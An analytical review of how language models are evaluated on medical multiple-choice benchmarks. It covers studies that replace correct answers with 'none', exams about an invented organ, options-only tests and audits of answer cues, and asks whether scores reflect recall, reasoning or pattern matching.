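Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, which has a larger share of reasoning questions than most medical benchmarks, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and it was for 68 of them. The other 32 presumably had a second option that became acceptable once the best one was gone.

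Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. This is a typical case of metatarsus adductus, which usually corrects itself, so the right answer in the original is "Reassurance". In the altered version, a test-taker who works out that the baby needs no treatment won't find that option, and will reject the others and choose "none". A test-taker who has no idea what to do, but feels that "Reassurance" goes with this description, will get the original question right and will probably choose a wrong option in the altered one.

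Removing an option doesn't change the medical problem, so Bedi and colleagues expected a model that reasons to do equally well on both versions. On this view, the score on the altered questions is the number of answers a model worked out, and the drop from its original score is the number it only recognised. GPT-4o answered 58 of the 68 original questions correctly and 33 of the altered ones, so it would have worked out 33 answers and only recognised 25.

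### How much six models lost

All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In the table, the brackets show newly calculated 95% intervals for each score, and the last column gives the paper's own interval for the drop in score.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% (84–97%) | 83.8% (73–91%) | 8.8 | 2.7–18.9 |
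| o3-mini | 95.6% (88–98%) | 79.4% (68–87%) | 16.2 | 10.8–29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% (78–94%) | 61.8% (50–72%) | 26.5 | 17.6–39.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% (84–97%) | 58.8% (47–70%) | 33.8 | 24.3–47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% (75–92%) | 48.5% (37–60%) | 36.8 | 28.4–51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% (70–88%) | 42.6% (32–54%) | 38.2 | 27.0–51.4 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, together fell from 94.1% to 81.6%, while the other four fell from 86.8% to 52.9%. Every model wrote out its reasoning, so the reasoning models' advantage must come from more than writing before they answer.

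With only 68 questions, the order of the models within each group is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right after the change and o3-mini got eleven fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. Bedi and colleagues report that even DeepSeek-R1's drop is statistically significant. Under an exact version of their test, it is significant only if DeepSeek-R1 got none of the altered questions right that it had originally gotten wrong.

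The published intervals also seem to come from a slightly different set of questions, because every bound is a whole number of questions out of 74. The paper's text assigns three of the drops to different models than its table does. The figures here follow the table, where the counts add up. Neither discrepancy affects the broad result. If the clinician had checked all 1,273 questions in MedQA's American test set and kept the same proportion, about 865 would have remained, and the intervals would have been less than a third as wide.

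Differences between models may not carry over to other exams. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco introduced this way of altering questions in *None of the Others* (2025) and tested it on 13,346 MMLU questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84% to 58%, a much smaller drop than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, from 86% to 40%. On MedQA, Claude's accuracy dropped less than GPT-4o's. The prompts differed as well as the exams, since only Bedi and colleagues told the models to reason step by step.

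All of these models are now old. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted that the study omitted the newest reasoning models of its time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have done better.

### Recognising an answer and recalling one

Even if the inference worked perfectly, it wouldn't separate recall from reasoning. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) made the same change to a question about an elderly man with a hernia. The question describes exactly where the hernia comes through the abdominal wall, including the blood vessels that border the spot on its outer side, and asks what a hernia there is called. The original options were oblique inguinal, scrotal, direct inguinal, femoral and spigelian. The researchers replaced the correct answer, direct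 inguinal, with "none of the answers is correct".

A student who has memorised the anatomy can recall the name "direct inguinal hernia", see that it is missing and choose "none", which takes no more reasoning than the original question did. A student who only vaguely associates the description with an inguinal hernia will probably choose "oblique inguinal". The altered question therefore separates students who can recall the name from those who can only recognise it in a list, and both groups rely on memory.

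Bedi and colleagues' results are better evidence about this second distinction. A model that gets the original question right and the altered version wrong may be unable to produce the answer without seeing it. The researchers could have tested this by removing all the options and asking the models to write the answer. If a model wrote "reassurance" for the newborn but still chose a treatment when "none" was the right option, it knew the answer and failed for another reason. The models' written reasoning could also have shown this, but the paper doesn't report whether any of them named the missing answer.

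### Why rejecting every option is harder

On the original question, a test-taker can stop after finding an option that is clearly right. With that option removed, they must either be confident enough in an unlisted answer to reject every option or rule out each option separately. This is especially awkward in medicine, where exams often ask for the best next step, because the second-best step may still be reasonable.

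In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example from MMLU. The question asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. The researchers tried to leave out such questions by having GPT-4o judge which ones could take a "none" option, but its judgments matched people's only 72.4% of the time on a sample of 200. Bedi and colleagues' use of a clinician is a strength here, although a second clinician working independently would have shown how debatable the 68 questions were.

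A model can also get an altered question right despite a medical error. If it wrongly concludes that the newborn needs an operation that isn't among the options, it will choose "none" and get the point. The altered score may therefore be too high for some models and too low for others.

People also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, a loss of about a third of their right answers. On the MedQA questions, DeepSeek-R1 lost about a tenth of its right answers and o3-mini about a sixth, while the other four models lost between 30% and 47%. The two reasoning models lost a smaller share than the students, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about the same share. The comparison is rough because the students took different exams, but it is a reason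 not to treat such a loss as proof that a test-taker doesn't reason.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about cause and effect. Small changes to the wording often made both people and models fail, and the 142 people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2. Researchers could easily make the missing comparison for MedQA by giving a group of doctors the same 68 questions, showing each doctor half of them in the original version and half in the altered one.

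### Models that avoid "none"

Exam writers often include "none of the above" as an option, but according to Sánchez Salido and colleagues it is usually wrong. A model trained on many such exams may have learned to avoid it. On the altered MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that didn't know the answers would have chosen "none" more often than that.

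The Polish study has the most detailed evidence on this. Lasik and colleagues added over 15,000 questions to an existing collection of Polish medical exams, mostly from specialist exams for pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. The full set has 38,431 questions, some of them in English versions, and the researchers could alter 68% of them in at least one of four ways:

- Some questions list several statements and offer combinations such as "1 and 2" as options. The researchers removed the combinations and had the model list every true statement.
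- Others have options such as "answers A and B are correct". The researchers removed these, and the model had to choose every correct answer.
- In a third group, they replaced the correct answer with "none of the answers is correct".
- In the last group, they removed the options, and the model had to write its own answer.

They tested 21 models, none of them a flagship commercial model. The strongest was Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from China. On the first three kinds of change combined, it lost 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones. The next strongest, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, lost 37.6 and 32.5 points.

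These combined figures don't show the large differences between the changes. The table gives simple averages over the seven sets of exams, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Change | Qwen3.5-122B, original | Qwen3.5-122B, altered | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every true statement | 73.5% | 48.5% | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Choose every correct answer | 76.2% | 48.2% | 66.9% | 51.2% |
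| "None" replaces the correct answer | 79.8% | 46.0% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Write the answer without options | not reported | 63.1% | not reported | 45.5% |

Llama 3.3 did about as well as the stronger Qwen model when it had to choose every correct answer. When "none" was correct, it scored 10.0%, half the score expected from random guessing among five options. But it wrote acceptable answers to 45.5% of a different set of questions, which had no options. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked those answers somewhat more generously than medical experts did. Even so, a gap of 35 points is hard to explain if Llama fails on "none" questions only because it can't produce the answer.

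Written reasoning may help a model choose "none" when it is the correct answer. In the Polish study's "none" test, the models could give only a letter, and Llama's score on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates fell from 82.6% to 14.1%. In Bedi and colleagues' study, Llama reasoned in writing, and its score fell from nearly the same starting point to only 42.6%.

A model can also favour "none". MediPhi, a small medical model trained mainly on English, improved from an average of 34.4% to 59.7% on the Polish-language exams when "none" became the right answer. On the English version of the graduates' exam, it fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. Lasik and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the "none" option, so the gain is not evidence that MediPhi reasons better in Polish. A model's answering habits can raise or lower its score by 25 points.

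The other changes make the questions harder in different ways. One question gives three statements about complications of chemotherapy, the first two of which are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that the first statement is true and the third is false can choose "1, 2" without knowing anything about the second. Without these combinations, the candidate has to judge all three statements. The lower scores on such questions therefore show that the options had helped models answer correctly despite gaps in their knowledge. This is a good reason to distrust the original scores, but it is only weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

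### Separating habit from ability

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, all reasoning in writing, with "none" replacing either a wrong option or the right one. When it replaced a wrong option, the models ranked almost exactly as they did on the original questions. When it replaced the right one, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. An unfamiliar option therefore doesn't confuse models by its presence alone. But a model that never chose "none" would produce the same pattern, so the test can't show whether accuracy fell because models habitually avoid "none" or because they lack the knowledge.

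Their training experiment comes closer to an answer. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own right and wrong answers to MMLU practice questions, including versions where "none" was the right option and versions where it was a wrong one. They compared it with a model trained only on questions without a "none" option.

| MMLU questions | Without "none" training | With "none" training |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 63.2% | 63.6% |
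| "None" is the right answer | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is a wrong option | 64.1% | 54.7% |

Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, so the model probably hadn't learned much new material. Its accuracy when "none" was right doubled, rising about 29 points. Part of that gain came from choosing "none" more readily, since accuracy fell about 9 points when "none" was wrong. But the gain was much larger than the loss, so the model had also become better at telling when "none" was correct. Most of its original failure seems to have come from a skill or habit that a little practice could change, not from lacking the answers. This was one small model, and the larger ones Bedi and colleagues tested might respond differently.

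The same approach would work for the 68 MedQA questions. Researchers could give each model some practice questions on which "none" is right as often as any other option, then test it on questions where "none" is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If most of the drop disappeared, the models had been able to identify the correct answers before the practice.

### Whether the loss is larger on recall questions

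If the drop measured reliance on recall, it should be larger on questions that need only a remembered fact than on questions that need reasoning. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, but by 61% in human aging and 66% in business ethics. They suggest that in mathematics a model first calculates an answer and then looks for it among the options, which makes a missing answer easy to detect.

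That could be because reasoning protects a model, but a simpler explanation also fits. A calculated number is either in the list or not, whereas an option about ethics can be partly right. The loss on global facts, a subject that mostly tests recall, was only 28%. So how exact the answer is may matter more than whether the model has to reason to reach it.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* compares the two kinds of task directly, though with only one benchmark for each. SciQ has school science questions that mostly test recall, and MathQA has math word problems. The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models with and without written reasoning. Across all combinations, the median loss was 34.6 points when "none" replaced the right answer and only 1.2 points when it replaced a wrong one.

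Every model lost accuracy on both benchmarks. On SciQ the loss was large for every model, and written reasoning only partly reduced it. On MathQA, written reasoning helped some models much more. With it, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 scored higher on the original questions and lost less when the correct answer was removed, while Llama 3.1 still lost a lot. We'd expect this if models can calculate an answer in writing but mostly recognise facts. But the comparison between the benchmarks is uneven, because the models started from very different scores. Without written reasoning, Gemma 3 12B got 93.5% on SciQ and 32.2% on MathQA, so its MathQA score had far less room to fall.

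The researchers also looked for signs of the difference inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from these numbers before the model began its answer. On SciQ, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B was 69 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. On MathQA, it was only 11 points more accurate, at 35%. For two other models, the classifiers did little better than choosing the most common answer on MathQA and on the logic benchmark LogiQA.

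On recall benchmarks, the model therefore often has the right answer before it writes any reasoning. This happens much less often on reasoning benchmarks. But this finding adds little to what the models' direct answers already show, because a classifier can hardly find an answer that the model doesn't have yet. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B got 94.7% on SciQ and 38.6% on MathQA.

The other internal measurements are less informative. The researchers counted how many of the numbers were close to zero in the early layers. The benchmarks seemed to differ, but much of the variation disappeared when "Answer:" was added to the end of every question. There was no significant difference between recall and reasoning benchmarks before or after this change. The researchers also found that a model's attention, meaning how it spreads weight over the words in the text, fluctuated more when it was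 producing a wrong answer. This may help to detect mistakes, but it happened on SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA alike, so it doesn't distinguish recall from reasoning.

The researchers present all these results as associations, not causes, and took the measurements only on questions with their original options. Running the classifier on the altered questions would be more useful. If it still identified "none" as correct when the model chose another option, the model would have contained the information needed to answer correctly but not used it.

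## A medical exam about an invented organ

When researchers replace the correct option in a real exam question, a model can still draw on real medical facts. To take away those facts, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented a gland near the heart, the Glianorex, and had language models write an exam about it. Other models, which couldn't have learned anything about the organ, averaged 63.8% on the exam's four-option questions. Two physicians each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing. A model can therefore answer correctly without recalling the fact in question, and possibly without reasoning its way to the answer.

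### An exam with nothing to recall

A physician wrote a short description of the Glianorex, covering its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote questions from one subsection at a time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 264 questions and Claude 224. The two models also translated the questions into French.

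Fourteen models answered directly, without seeing the textbooks. They averaged 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. GPT-4o did best overall in English, with 74% on GPT-4 Turbo's questions and 72% on Claude's. Even Mistral 7B, a small model, got 59% and 54%.

The physicians answered a sample of only 100 English questions, so their score of 27% is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 36%. Even the top of that range is far below the models' scores. The physicians said that many questions required them to recall invented terms, so they guessed. Their scores may understate what people could do if they looked for clues.

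### Three ways to find the right option

One question describes a 45-year-old night-shift worker with mood swings and tremors. He gets little exercise, drinks alcohol and eats food low in micronutrients. The correct option includes a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, adjusting his body clock and managing stress. Two of the wrong options propose surgery or a transplant.

A test-taker could choose the correct option from general medical knowledge, because doctors usually try lifestyle changes before surgery. They could also infer it from the wording by matching each part of the treatment to a problem in the case. Or they could choose the longest option. Length would then be an answer cue, a feature of the options or wording that lets someone find the right answer without knowledge or reasoning.

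Other cues come from how the options relate to each other. Another question, from the French version, asks which test, hormone and treatment fit a man with disturbed sleep.

| Option | Test | Hormone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C-ELIS | Nocturnin | Drugs targeting Nocturnin |
| B | Synaptic assay | Somnolabilin | Lifestyle changes |
| C | C-ELIS | Somnolabilin | Drugs targeting Somnolabilin |
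| D | Sleep recording | Nocturnin | Chronotherapy |

Question writers often make wrong options by changing parts of the right one, so the right option tends to share the most parts with the others. Here, C-ELIS and drug treatment both appear only in options A and C, so a test-taker can narrow the choice to those two without knowing what C-ELIS is. The question also mentions a high level of Somnolabilin at night, which points to C, the correct answer.

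General medical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the models' success, because the physicians had it too. If many questions were like the one about the night-shift worker, the physicians should have clearly beaten chance, unless they had stopped trying. The models also didn't depend on recognising their own style of writing, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on the English questions it wrote and 69% on those Claude wrote.

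### Hiding the question

Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the exam with and without the question text. The table shows its average accuracy across the two languages.

| What the model saw | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Options only | 46.5% | 45.5% |

When shown only the answer options, the model still scored more than 20 points above chance, nearly half of its lead over chance with the full question. Option length doesn't seem to explain this, since the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others. Adding the question text raised the score by another 23.6 points. Some of that gain may come from real inference and some from matching words in the question to words in an option, and this test can't separate the two.

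This version of DeepSeek-V3 came out after the first paper on the Glianorex, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (2024), so its training data could have included the questions. But it scored about the same as the best of the older models, so any contamination probably made little difference.

Writing out its reasoning hardly changed the model's scores, although it had no facts about the organ to recall. So when written reasoning doesn't help, a model may be relying on answer cues rather than recall.

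Griot and colleagues also read some of the model's written reasoning and found three patterns. The model made up facts about the organ, which usually led to wrong answers. It treated the invented diseases like real ones, which sometimes helped. It also used exam technique, writing in one case that highly specific answers are often correct when the others are generic. The paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred or led to a right answer, and the written reasoning may not show how the model actually chose its answers.

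Replacing the invented names with neutral codes would be a useful further test. For example, "Somnolabilin", which sounds related to sleep, could become "Hormone 2". If scores fell sharply, that would mean the models had been drawing on the meaning of the names.

### How far the result applies to real exams

Real exams may contain fewer cues than the Glianorex exam. A language model wrote each of its right answers from a textbook passage and made up three wrong ones, which may have left differences that other models can detect. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, the only one of the three that combines human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones. But the models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the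 12 tests, including most of those on MMLU, so cues are not limited to options that models wrote.

People may not notice the cues that models use. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, 128 medical students and physicians answered 24 expert-reviewed questions written by GPT-4o and 24 written by people. The two sets were about equally difficult, and the participants couldn't tell which questions GPT-4o had written. The physicians in the Glianorex study rated the questions' English nearly 7 out of 7 but couldn't find the answers that models found.

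Human examiners also leave cues. According to *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, the US National Board of Medical Examiners publishes guidelines to keep questions from rewarding test-taking skill, but technical flaws still appear in questions that medical teachers write. On the Spanish specialty exams, always choosing the longest option would have beaten blind guessing by nearly 10 points.

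*From Small to Large* tested how much current models depend on the options in real medical questions. When the researchers withheld the options and had the models write their answers, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on MedQA fell from 94.7% to 76.5%. Some of this drop is probably because a question that asks "which of the following" can have several good answers without the options. Lasik and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the options only from questions that make sense without them.

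In another test, the models saw only the options and had to guess the question. The strongest model guessed about a quarter of the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked 120 successful guesses and judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook associations, without any memory of the question. The options in real medical questions can therefore reveal a good deal about what is being asked. But the researchers never asked the models to choose an answer from the options alone, so they have no figure directly comparable to DeepSeek's 46.5%.

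Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. However, stronger models are also better at inference, which could produce the same relationship.

Extra medical training raised scores on questions about the invented organ too. Two medical models built on Mistral 7B scored 5 to 6 points higher than it did in English, although neither had learned anything about the Glianorex. Griot and colleagues write that this didn't happen in French, but in their detailed results one of the two scored about 7 points higher than Mistral 7B in that language.

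### When success without the question is a flaw

A model that answers without seeing the question may still be reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also read samples of the models' written reasoning. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

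Other successes came from shallow cues. One ARC question is about which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

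### An audit of twelve benchmarks

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks for three kinds of flaw. They counted a question as contaminated if it appeared online, and as having a shortcut if models chose the right answer from the options alone but failed to guess what the question was. They checked for writing errors using 19 rules from education research, which cover problems such as vague wording, implausible wrong options and grammar that doesn't fit the question. The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

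| Benchmark | Found online | Shortcuts | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| ARC | 39% | 6% | 43% |
| AQuA | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| MMLU | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | 6% | 10% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 6% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 14% | 100% |

The first four benchmarks come from student exams and have fewer writing errors than the other eight in the audit. The rates are approximate because the automated judges agreed with human labels 82% of the time on shortcuts and writing errors, and 71% on contamination. The judges also flagged far more of MMLU as appearing online than the 13.8% that Reddy M and Karmakar found with a different search method.

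The audit may have undercounted shortcuts, because a model can guess the question and still choose its answer from a cue in the options. Models chose the right answer to 83% of the TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but the audit counted only 6% as shortcuts because the models could usually guess the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model trained on the options alone also reached 83% on a second version of TruthfulQA.

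Removing the flawed questions had little effect on how ten models ranked. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed either the contaminated questions or those with shortcuts. When they removed questions with two or more writing errors, some models moved by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, which fell from first to second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random was enough to move Gemini up to second.

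Writing errors affected the scores more than the rankings. Models averaged 75% on questions with two or more errors and 83% on the rest, though the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Bad writing may therefore lower scores, even though contamination and cues can inflate them. Questions with shortcuts were no easier on average than those without.

The audit also suggests that model-written options don't always add shortcuts. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU's questions with wrong options from language models, and these are more often implausible or accidentally correct. One question has "zero" as its answer and "does not change" as a supposedly wrong option, although here they mean the same thing. But a separate comparison put the shortcut rate at 12% for both benchmarks. The audit didn't cover specialised medical benchmarks, so it can't show how common cues are in MedQA.

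### What is left after subtracting recall

Answer cues make it harder to measure reasoning, even for someone who knows exactly which questions test recall. Suppose a model gets 60% on the remaining questions, each with four options. Correcting for blind guessing lowers this to 46.7%. But if the model could score 46.5% from the options alone, as DeepSeek-V3 did on the Glianorex exam, blind guessing is the wrong baseline. Using 46.5% instead of 25% in the same formula gives

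(0.60 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) ≈ 0.25

The reasoning score would then be about 25%. That could be too low, because some success without the question comes from real inference, and real exams may have fewer cues than the Glianorex exam. To find a better baseline, testers would have to give the model only the answer options from the same reasoning questions and check how it chose its answers.
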